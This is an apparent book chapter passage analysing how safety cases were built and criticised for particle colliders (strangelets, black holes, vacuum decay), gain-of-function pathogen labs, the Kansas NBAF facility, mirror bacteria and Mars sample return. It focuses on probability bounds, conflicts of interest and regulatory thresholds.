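Those reasons all depend on theories about a form of matter that nobody has seen. The reviewers therefore looked for evidence that would hold even if the theories were wrong, and found it in cosmic rays. These are nuclei and other particles that travel through space at close to the speed of light. They have been colliding with things for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than any machine can reach.

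The argument works as follows. Suppose that nature has carried out N collisions like those in the machine, and that each has the same small probability p of starting a catastrophe. The chance that none of them did so is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If p were as large as 3/N, the chance of a clean record would be only 5%. A clean record therefore suggests that p is at most a few times 1/N, which physicists usually round to 1/N. If the machine will carry out n collisions, its total risk is at most about n/N.

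The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and its soil contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei from space strike iron nuclei on the Moon about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second, or about 10²⁸ times over its lifetime. Since the Moon has survived these collisions, the total risk from 2 × 10¹¹ collisions at RHIC would be at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The lunar collisions aren't quite like those at RHIC. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet produced would move at great speed and probably break up in the lunar soil. At RHIC two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. To allow for this, Jaffe and colleagues counted each lunar collision as only a millionth of a RHIC collision. The 10²⁸ lunar collisions also involve iron, which is lighter than the gold used at RHIC, and most have far less energy than RHIC's. The bound depends heavily on which of these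 differences matter.

| Lunar collisions that count | Number over the Moon's lifetime | Bound in the first version | Bound in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energies | 10²⁸ | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at lower energies | 10²³ | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
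| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | None | None |

These are upper bounds on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years. The table converts the first version's results, which were given in a different form. Kent's summary has slightly different figures for the middle two rows. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the top row because they thought strangelets were easier to make at lower energies and iron was heavy enough to make them. If only collisions that exactly match RHIC's count as evidence, the Moon's survival does not show that RHIC is safe.

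Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a closer natural match to RHIC's collisions. Two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on in deep space, and a strangelet from that collision could end up nearly at rest, as at RHIC. It would drift with the surrounding gas until the gas collapsed into a star. The strangelet would then consume the star, which would explode much like a supernova.

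They calculated that a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average. A galaxy with 25 billion stars would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year. Such a galaxy has at most about five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added another 50%, or 0.0025 a year. So p is less than 0.0025 / (2.5 × 10¹⁶), or 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. The risk from running RHIC for ten years is therefore at most 1 in 50 million. If strangelets consume stars slowly, without a visible explosion, the bound could be a hundred times weaker.

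Dar and colleagues assumed the worst on most points. They counted only collisions of very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy or above, and only strangelets that came out slowly. Jaffe and colleagues thought this was too cautious and that a realistic version would give about 10⁻²¹. But the argument also depends on strangelets surviving for the millions of years it takes a star to form. A strangelet that lasted more than a ten-millionth of a second but far less than millions of years could destroy the Earth if it were made at RHIC, while those made in space decayed harmlessly.

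The Moon argument closes this loophole, because a strangelet there would be surrounded by nuclei from the start. The star argument closes the Moon argument's own loophole, which is that strangelets might be produced only at low speeds. Neither argument works if both loopholes apply at once. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several other ways around the bounds, though none weakened the theoretical case against strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues considered such combinations of loopholes highly contrived but conceded that they left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. The case for RHIC's safety therefore rested mainly on theory.

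Dar and colleagues acknowledged that their bound was weaker for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was then building. The LHC would collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy, and natural collisions become much rarer as energy rises. The safety margin therefore falls by a factor of 30^3.2, or about 53,000, which leaves a bound of roughly 1 in 1,000 over ten years. If we assume that iron collisions produce strangelets as readily as lead collisions, the bound improves by about eleven orders of magnitude.

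### How the reassurance changed

In the 1999 first version of the Brookhaven review, the panel wrote that the middle two cases in the table still left "a comfortable margin of error". A bound of 1 in 10,000 on the destruction of the Earth is not comfortable by any ordinary standard. The panel also described the bound from Dar and colleagues as 10⁸ times below "the value required for the safety of RHIC". That value was the probability at which RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet on average during its lifetime, so a machine could meet this requirement and still be quite likely to destroy the planet.

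Dar and colleagues made the same mistake when they wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year and a bound of 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, the upper bound on the number of catastrophes reaches one after 500 million years. In both cases, physicists treated the level of risk at which disaster becomes likely as the threshold for an acceptable project.

After Kent criticised these statements, the panel took them out. In the final version, Jaffe and colleagues write that they "do not attempt to decide" what upper limit is acceptable or to weigh the probability against the consequences. They also say that their case relies on "compelling physics arguments" and that the empirical bounds are not central to it.

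Kent considers this position scientifically defensible, but says it was not the one the public had heard. As Kent understands it, the US government approved the experiments based on the first version. Neither the panel nor Brookhaven seems to have asked for approval again or drawn attention to the change, and in October 2002 Brookhaven's website still sent readers to the original version.

Nobody had set a maximum acceptable risk in advance, so no one could check the bounds against one. Kent later compared the bounds with limits in radiation safety and argued that an acceptable risk would have to be far lower than any of the bounds.

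### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Brookhaven panel had also dismissed the risk from black holes. Gravity between the particles in a RHIC collision is weaker than the nuclear force by a factor of at least 10²², and the panel called a dangerous accelerator "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. But about two years later, in 2001, two teams of theorists pointed out that gravity could be much stronger at very short distances if space has hidden extra dimensions. One of the theorists, Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, suggested that the LHC might then make a black hole every second.

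CERN's 2003 safety study concluded that the collider would produce black holes if these theories were right. It still found no conceivable risk, because Stephen Hawking had shown in 1974 that black holes should radiate energy, which would make ones this small evaporate almost at once. But no one has observed Hawking radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, one of the main contributors to the theory, and Ralf Schützhold called it an open question whether real black holes emit this radiation. Unruh later told the New York Times that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. Most physicists agreed, but CERN wanted a safety argument that did not depend on evaporation.

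In 2008, Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, calculated how fast a black hole made by the collider would grow inside the Earth if it did not evaporate. A new black hole would be so much smaller than an atom that it would pass through rock and rarely hit anything. If the universe has seven or more dimensions, counting time, the black hole would need at least six billion years to become dangerous, by which time the Sun will probably have swallowed the Earth. With five dimensions, the minimum fell to 300,000 years, which Giddings and Mangano did not think was long enough to be reassuring.

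They then turned to cosmic rays and met the same problem as the RHIC reviewers. Any black hole created by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through the Earth, while the LHC's opposing beams could create one slow enough to stay. The survival of the Earth, and even of the Sun, was therefore weak evidence that the LHC was safe, and they needed to consider objects dense enough to stop a fast black hole.

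Neutron stars are dense enough to stop such a black hole. A tablespoon of one would weigh more than 10 trillion pounds. But their magnetic fields can slow incoming cosmic rays so much that the collisions are less energetic than the LHC's. White dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of ordinary stars, are less dense, and many also have strong magnetic fields. Giddings and Mangano identified eight that are massive enough and old enough, with weak enough fields, to test the risk. If cosmic rays could make the dangerous kind of black hole, some would have stopped inside these stars and destroyed them long ago.

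Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The LHC Safety Assessment Group, made up of five CERN physicists, used their work to write the official review, which found "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then described the review as proof that excluded "any possibility" of danger. Johnson observes that as the papers moved up through CERN, they described the danger as insignificant, then inconceivable, then impossible, although the evidence had not changed. The committee also included the Sun among the bodies whose survival it cited as proof, which Giddings and Mangano had been careful not to do.

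Only the word "significance" in these conclusions implies a threshold, and Giddings and Mangano never say what probability they would have considered significant. Like the RHIC panel, the LHC reviewers argued that the danger did not exist and did not say what probability of disaster would be acceptable.

Giddings and Mangano's argument is nonetheless much stronger than the one it replaced. The white dwarfs are needed only if several unlikely things are all true, including extra dimensions of the right size and black holes that fail to evaporate. Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, objected that some black holes might be small enough to slip through a white dwarf, and that in one model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, black holes might endanger the Earth but not a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano disputed the second point but had not answered the first by the time Johnson wrote in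 2009. That year Casadio and Harms, with Sergio Fabi, argued from their earlier work that the LHC posed no danger.

Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist, calculated that a black hole might destroy the Earth a little over five years after the first collisions at full energy. The LHC has been close to full energy since 2015, so that prediction looks wrong. Slower scenarios are harder to rule out by waiting. In 2008 John Ellis, a member of the safety group, told CERN staff that they would know within weeks of the collider starting that the group was right. A few weeks without a disaster could not show that, because the group's own argument included black holes that take 300,000 years to grow.

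### Why our own survival is weak evidence

The 2008 safety group also argued that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth, "and the planet still exists". Apart from the problem of fast black holes, this kind of reasoning is unreliable because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, as *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had already explained.

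Suppose that every planet had a 90% chance of destruction in each billion years. Out of 10,000 planets, one would be left after four billion years. Anyone living there would see from the rocks that their planet had survived all that time, and might conclude that planets are rarely destroyed. We would see the same long history on Earth whether such catastrophes are common or rare.

The remedy is to look at things whose destruction would have left observers alive. None of the other planets has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and astronomers have found many stars more than ten billion years old. The eight white dwarfs are good evidence for the same reason. The Moon is slightly weaker evidence, because its destruction might have destroyed the Earth too.

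Vacuum decay would leave no such evidence. Empty space may be only temporarily stable, like a ball in a small hollow on a hillside, and a violent enough collision might knock it into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it coming or observe that it had happened elsewhere. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees tried to rule this out by estimating that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by this number gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would trigger the change, the smallest bound in the debate. But people could exist to make this estimate only if all of those collisions had been harmless, so our existence does not by itself show that the risk is this low.

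Tegmark and Bostrom got around this by using the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose that catastrophes destroy regions of space at random, on average once in τ years. The chance that a region lasts until time t is e^(−t/τ), so planets that form late are less likely to have observers. If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form, the birth dates that observers see follow

f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

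The Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than five billion, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. From models of planet formation, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is at least 1.1 billion years. Using the Brookhaven review's conclusion that natural collisions are at least a thousand times more likely than accelerators to cause a disaster, they calculated an upper bound of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators, which they called reassuringly small.

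Kent replied, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that the argument contains a fundamental error. An asteroid or a strangelet can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. After that, early and late planets face the same risk for the same length of time, so we can't infer the danger from the date the Earth formed. This objection seems right for most of the catastrophes that Tegmark and Bostrom discuss. It is weaker for the decay of empty space, which would destroy a region whether or not it contained a planet yet, and Tegmark and Bostrom needed their argument most for that case.

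Kent's other objection is harder to answer. Under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, natural collisions are only about ten times more dangerous than accelerators, not a thousand times. That would raise the bound from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ a year, even if everything else were correct. Kent also said that even 10⁻¹² was not reassuring, given the stakes.

Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not cover dangers that only technology makes possible, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. Collider physicists can use evidence from nature because collisions similar to those in their experiments already happen there.

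### Who did the reviewing

The people reviewing these machines generally wanted them to run. Brookhaven's director chose the RHIC panel, and one of its members, Wit Busza, led one of the collider's own experiments. Dar and colleagues were working at CERN, which was planning similar collisions. CERN called its 2003 panel independent, though one of the six members was a CERN physicist. It did not describe the 2008 group that way, and all five members came from its theory division. CERN did not employ Giddings while he was working on the white dwarf paper, but it had already approved him for a visiting position.

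Physicists had also seen the US Congress cancel a larger collider in Texas in 1993, after spending $2 billion on it, and many people in the field had lost their jobs. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist and former secretary general of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, wrote in 2000 that most colleagues seemed more concerned with how their statements would affect public relations than with complete objectivity. In 2010 Ellis told *Physics World* that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", because the same cosmic-ray argument applied to every new worry.

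An interest in the outcome does not make an argument wrong, and the reviewers published their arguments in enough detail for others to check, which is how Kent found the mistakes. But a reviewer who already knows the answer has little reason to look hard for a flaw. Kent proposed agreeing on acceptable limits well before any particular experiment, and leaving the debate to experts with no stake in it. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, doubts that truly disinterested experts exist in this field, since about half of the world's particle physicists do research at CERN and most of the others know them.

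### What the courts did

Courts can order people to stop an activity that endangers life. In 1946 a US appeals court overruled a judge who had refused to stop coal mining that might have made the ground sink under a railway. It said that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would shut down almost any experiment that carries any risk.

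No court has applied it to a collider. In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC, in which the US government was a partner. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without deciding whether the LHC was dangerous. CERN has legal immunity in its host countries, Switzerland and France. When Johnson wrote in 2009, no court had ruled on the danger in any lawsuit against the collider. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the Hawaii dismissal, and Germany's Constitutional Court turned away a similar complaint.

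People therefore had no forum in which to object to a risk that everyone on Earth shared. Ellis himself told CERN staff about a poll in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk.

Judges usually handle risk by asking experts for a probability and weighing it against the benefits. Johnson argues that this works badly for the LHC, though without claiming that the collider is dangerous. The experts have an interest in the result, and their calculation may need knowledge that the experiment is meant to provide, such as whether black holes evaporate or how many dimensions there are. A tiny calculated probability also means little if the chance that the calculation is wrong is larger.

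Johnson would instead have judges examine how the safety case was made. They would ask whether its theoretical foundations might be defective, whether the scientific work was careful, whether the people involved were too ready to believe what suited them, and who had influence over those people. A judge who does not understand strangelets can still ask why Brookhaven's website continued to offer the public a safety review that its own panel had corrected.

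## Pathogen research and samples from Mars

Collider reviewers had no accidents to learn from, but laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have had many, so risk assessors there can start by counting infected workers. Even so, two leading estimates of the danger differ by a factor of several million.

The dispute is about potential pandemic pathogens. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) defines these as pathogens that may be highly contagious and highly deadly and are not currently present in people. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that a team at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Researchers call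 such work gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen an ability it lacked. Supporters of the work hoped to learn which mutations in wild viruses should cause alarm.

### From an infected worker to a pandemic

For a laboratory accident to cause a pandemic, a worker has to catch the pathogen and start an outbreak, and the outbreak has to escape control. The expected deaths from one laboratory in one year are therefore

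E = a × b × c × D

where a is the number of infected workers per laboratory-year, b is the chance that an infected worker starts an outbreak, c is the chance that the outbreak spreads worldwide, and D is the number of people a pandemic would kill.

Suppose a is 0.2%, half of infected workers start an outbreak, and one outbreak in five spreads worldwide. The chance of a pandemic is then 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000 a year. If a pandemic would kill 20 million people, this one laboratory would cause an expected 4,000 deaths a year. HSE's proposed limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people is also 1 in 5,000 a year, so the laboratory would just meet a limit meant for an accident with 400,000 times fewer deaths.

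Only the 0.2% in that example is a real figure. It comes from US records of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used it in a 2014 estimate for work on enhanced influenza. They combined b and c into a single chance that an infection becomes a pandemic, and put it between 5% and 60%.

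| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an infection becomes a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | About 0.1% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 2 million | 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 200 | 1.4 million |

An ethical review of the debate, *Gain-of-Function Research*, gives their range of expected deaths as 2,000 to 1.4 million. The 2,000 comes from multiplying the lowest death toll by the highest probability. Using the lowest probability instead gives 200. The highest death toll is about what would result if a third of the 7 billion people then alive caught the virus and 60% of those infected died.

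Lipsitch and Inglesby also estimated, from the records of a US government institute, a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per worker-year. That is about five times the rate per laboratory-year, even though a laboratory usually has several workers. The accident rates in the two sets of records therefore differ by well over a factor of five. One possible reason is that laboratories don't report every infection.

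The risk grows with the number of laboratories. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would together have a 1.4% to 13% chance of causing a pandemic over ten years.

### Fouchier's 33 billion years

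Fouchier started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in the Rotterdam laboratory, and concluded that the lab would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. That is a yearly probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 3 million to 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

Both figures are probabilities of a pandemic, so the gap between them doesn't depend on the death toll. It comes entirely from how often workers become infected and how often an infection spreads. For Fouchier's estimate to hold at the average infection rate of 0.2% a year, only about one infection in 66 million could become a pandemic. If one infection in 20 did so, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, his laboratory could have only one infection every 1.65 billion years. If the difference were split evenly between the two steps, each would have to be roughly 2,000 to 6,000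 times safer than Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed.

Fouchier had a reasonable case for some reduction in the estimated risk. The Rotterdam team kept infected ferrets in sealed cabinets, vaccinated its staff against H5N1, and had antiviral drugs and quarantine ready in case of an accident. A national average is a poor guide to the risk at a laboratory that takes more care than most. The US records also contain no viral infections. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 11 laboratory infections between 2004 and 2010, all caused by bacteria or a fungus, and none of them killed anyone or spread to another person.

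But these records can't support a figure close to one in 33 billion years. Even if all 11 infected workers had caught contagious diseases and none had passed them on, the chance of an infected worker doing so could still be as high as 24%, by the same reasoning that physicists applied to the Moon's survival. The actual evidence is weaker, because the pathogens involved hardly ever pass between people.

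Such a low number can come only from multiplying the effects of many precautions. Seven precautions that each cut the risk tenfold reduce it ten-million-fold if they fail independently. Accidents often break that assumption. In early 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1 and unknowingly sent it to another laboratory. No one became ill, but precautions chosen for H5N1 are of little use when staff don't know they are handling it. If an unforeseen accident of this sort had even a one in a million chance per year of causing a pandemic, that risk would be more than 30,000 times the one Fouchier calculated.

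Pathogens have also escaped from laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens from 1975 to 2016. They include a smallpox outbreak linked to the University of Birmingham in the late 1970s and three laboratory-associated outbreaks of SARS, in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and Beijing in 2004. The Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory and killed one person. The influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Whether covid-19 began with a laboratory accident is still disputed, and the answer would affect any estimate based on the historical record.

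Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is the better guide to the risk at an ordinary laboratory. A very careful laboratory might be ten or a hundred times safer, but nobody has evidence that it is millions of times safer.

### What Gryphon measured

In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. During the pause, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of the research (Ritterson and Casagrande 2017, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*).

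Gryphon's study took eight months and had three parts: a quantitative assessment of accidents, a partly quantitative assessment of deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits. According to Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Gryphon measured how much the risk changes when a laboratory works with an enhanced pathogen instead of the wild type.

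This kind of comparison can show which experiments add the most danger, but not whether the total risk is acceptable, because an enhanced virus could be only slightly riskier than a wild one that was already too risky. Gryphon's task was to provide data, and the government did not set a numerical limit after the study.

Gryphon's work did produce absolute figures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites Gryphon's estimate of a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in US research on potential pandemic pathogens would cause a global pandemic. Gryphon also estimated that a laboratory outbreak of wild-type influenza could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. If an enhanced strain were no deadlier, expected deaths would be between 80 and 80,000 a year.

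Gryphon's probabilities cover all such US research, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's cover a single laboratory, so Gryphon was considerably more optimistic. But the bottom of its range is about 660,000 times Fouchier's figure for Rotterdam. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's range to allow for misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research is American. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. Multiplying by four also assumes that foreign laboratories are as safe as American ones, though they may be less safe or safer.

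In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) notes that outside experts had less than a month to comment on Gryphon's thousand-page report, and therefore covers only the chapter on accidents.

### The Kansas laboratory

The calculated risk from a laboratory can change a lot, as it did for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned the facility to replace an ageing laboratory on an island off Long Island. The new laboratory would be in the middle of a cattle-farming region and would study animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease, which is harmless to most people but spreads very quickly among cattle and pigs.

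The data and methods in DHS's 2010 risk assessment implied a 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), this figure covered only outbreaks from the two riskiest scenarios, in which the virus left on a contaminated object or with a worker who had not worn respiratory protection. News reports often treated it as the chance of any escape. KBIA (2012) put the cost of an outbreak at $9 billion to $50 billion.

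The council, which Congress had asked to check the assessment, found flawed methods and assumptions that might have led DHS to underestimate the danger, according to The Hagstrom Report's *Risk study on Kansas animal disease research facility still not definitive*.

DHS changed the design, redid the analysis and in March 2012 published a new figure of 0.1%. The estimated annual risk fell from about 2.4% to 0.002%, a factor of about 1,200. Supporters credited the new design, according to KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012). But DHS had also changed its method, so the two figures don't show how much safer the building had become.

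According to KBIA, Ron Trewyn, a vice president of Kansas State University, said the risk was only 0.008% without tornadoes and earthquakes, so those disasters made up more than nine-tenths of the new total. Oddly, ordinary failures, such as a contaminated tool or a careless worker, had gone from making an outbreak likely to contributing almost nothing.

The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, called the new assessment a "substantial improvement" that still "inadequately characterizes the risks", according to Lab Manager's *DHS Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab Still Technically Inadequate*. It considered the assumed rates of human error too optimistic. It also said DHS might not have modelled some important risks, because it had left parts of its emergency planning until later. KCUR's *Report Slams NBAF Risk Assessment* (2012) reports blunter criticism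 from committee members, including the verdict "Not trustworthy."

The council had criticised the 70% estimate as possibly too low and the 0.1% estimate as poorly supported, but gave no estimate of its own. Congress had made construction funding depend on a review of the assessment, not on any particular probability, so the dispute over the number did not settle whether to build. The government went ahead, and the laboratory opened in 2023.

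### Lists, reviews and pauses

US policy on dangerous pathogen research has never set a numerical limit on risk. The government has changed the rules repeatedly, and each time it has decided which research to control based on its subject or likely result.

| Date | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Oversight of "dual use research of concern" | Certain experiments on a list of dangerous agents |
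| October 2014 | Funding pause | Gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| 2017 | Review before funding | Enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent |
| May 2024 | A single policy to replace the earlier ones | A longer list of agents, and any pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function" research |
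| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding | Research likely to have any of seven dangerous results |

The 2017 rules ended the pause and replaced it with case-by-case review. Reviewers asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) draws a similar test from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments written after the Second World War. Asking about safer experiments is useful even when no one can agree on the risk. If a safer experiment would give the same knowledge, there is no reason to run the dangerous one, whether its risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Whether the benefits justify the risks depends on the size of the risk, which the rules left each panel to judge for itself.

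The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might have such an outcome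 goes to a new independent review body, which checks that it doesn't fall under the ban. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach that considers consequences.

The policy comes closest to a numerical threshold in its definitions. An experiment has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if the outcome is technically possible and highly unlikely. The policy doesn't specify whether a 1 in 100 chance is trivial. More importantly, the definition covers only the likelihood that the experiment will make a pathogen more dangerous, and the steps in the laboratory-escape calculation all come after that. Two laboratories planning the same experiment would therefore get the same assessment, even if one were a thousand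 times more likely to let the pathogen escape.

Several experts have criticised the policy. Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, thinks it could prove either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. Experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that it might weaken preparations for future outbreaks. The funding ban also does not cover privately funded research, and restricting that would need a new law. Nor does it cover purely computational work, including the design of new pathogens with software, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

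The changeover is not due to be complete by the end of 2026. The policy gives institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. One passage gives funding agencies 120 days to issue their own guidance, a deadline that passed on 17 November, while another gives them 180 days. The 2025 suspension lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body is in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers in July that work NIH had already flagged would stay paused until NIH set its requirements.

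### Mirror-image bacteria

In a December 2024 article in *Science*, 38 scientists asked researchers not to build a mirror bacterium unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror life themselves. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same hand for each type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite hand throughout. The scientists warned that it might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which recognise molecules partly by their shape. The viruses that normally keep bacteria in check could not infect it either. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away.

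The signatories gave no probability of catastrophe, and it is hard to see how they could have estimated one. No laboratory has records of accidents with mirror bacteria, and no one knows how well the bacteria would survive outdoors. The signatories relied on the severity of the worst case and on how little would be lost by stopping, since mirror molecules that can't reproduce would provide many of the medical benefits.

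Scientists have since debated where to draw the line between useful mirror molecules and steps towards a living cell. A footnote in the 2026 US policy adopts part of the proposal. It counts creating mirror organisms as making a biological agent more harmful, so such work is ineligible for federal money. Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against mirror life, and that scientists disagree about whether to ban it now.

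### One particle in a million

No mission has yet brought samples back from Mars, and nobody knows whether anything lives there. ESA requires that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle on Earth be no more than one in a million over the first 100 years after launch from Mars. The requirement, quoted in Stoll (2026), *2025 ESF MSR study*, applies to particles at least 0.01 micrometres across, about a tenth of the width of the smallest known bacteria.

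The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) traces the one-in-a-million threshold to a 1973 notice in the US government's official journal. The notice treated a risk of that size as "essentially zero", requiring no further action from regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration then adopted this threshold as a limit on the lifetime risk of cancer from eating meat with chemical residues, apparently without consulting many experts.

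Other regulators copied the figure and changed what it measured. Some use it as a lifetime risk of cancer, and others as a yearly risk of death, which comes to about 1 in 12,500 over 80 years. In medicine it is the chance that a sterilised item still carries a living microbe, a choice that US health officials have called "strictly arbitrary". The foundation's own survey contains a similar error. It lists HSE's one in a million as the line between tolerable and unacceptable risk, but HSE puts that line at 1 in 10,000 a year for the public and uses one in a million for broadly acceptable risks. The foundation admits that a justification for the figure is "almost impossible" to find.

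Aviation has a better-founded threshold because regulators started from a record of real crashes. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flying hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. European regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which gave a target of at most one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They guessed that an aircraft had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each one a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours.

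The one-in-a-million limit was first applied to Mars samples in 1999, when John Rummel, NASA's planetary protection officer, put it in a draft requirement for a joint mission with France. Rummel chose a level that the public and governments already accepted elsewhere, and that was strict enough to reveal a mission's design problems and costs. In 2012 the European Science Foundation's advisers, who are often wrongly credited with the limit, kept it but reduced the particle size from 0.2 to 0.01 micrometres, because biologists had found smaller microbes and were paying more attention to viruses and loose packets of genes. A further review in 2025 kept both figures and called the one-in-a-million limit "a practical convention".

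The limit applies to the chance of a release, not the chance of a catastrophe. For a Martian organism to do widespread damage, a particle would have to escape with something alive in it, and the organism would then have to survive, multiply, spread, and cause disease or displace life on Earth. Engineers can estimate the chance of the first step from the design of the spacecraft. Because nobody can calculate the chances of the later steps, the advisers insisted that their figure was not an acceptable level of risk, although they thought serious harm unlikely. A mission that met the limit would have at most a one in a million chance of causing a disaster this way, and probably a far smaller one.

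The advisers also considered how cautious to be when the consequences are unknown. Under the strictest form of the precautionary principle, no one may carry out an activity until they have shown that it poses no appreciable risk. This is roughly the rule proposed for mirror bacteria in the 2024 appeal. Applying it to Mars would mean cancelling the mission, because nobody can show that the samples are harmless without studying them. The advisers preferred to require the best available containment technology, which would also have to meet the one-in-a-million limit.

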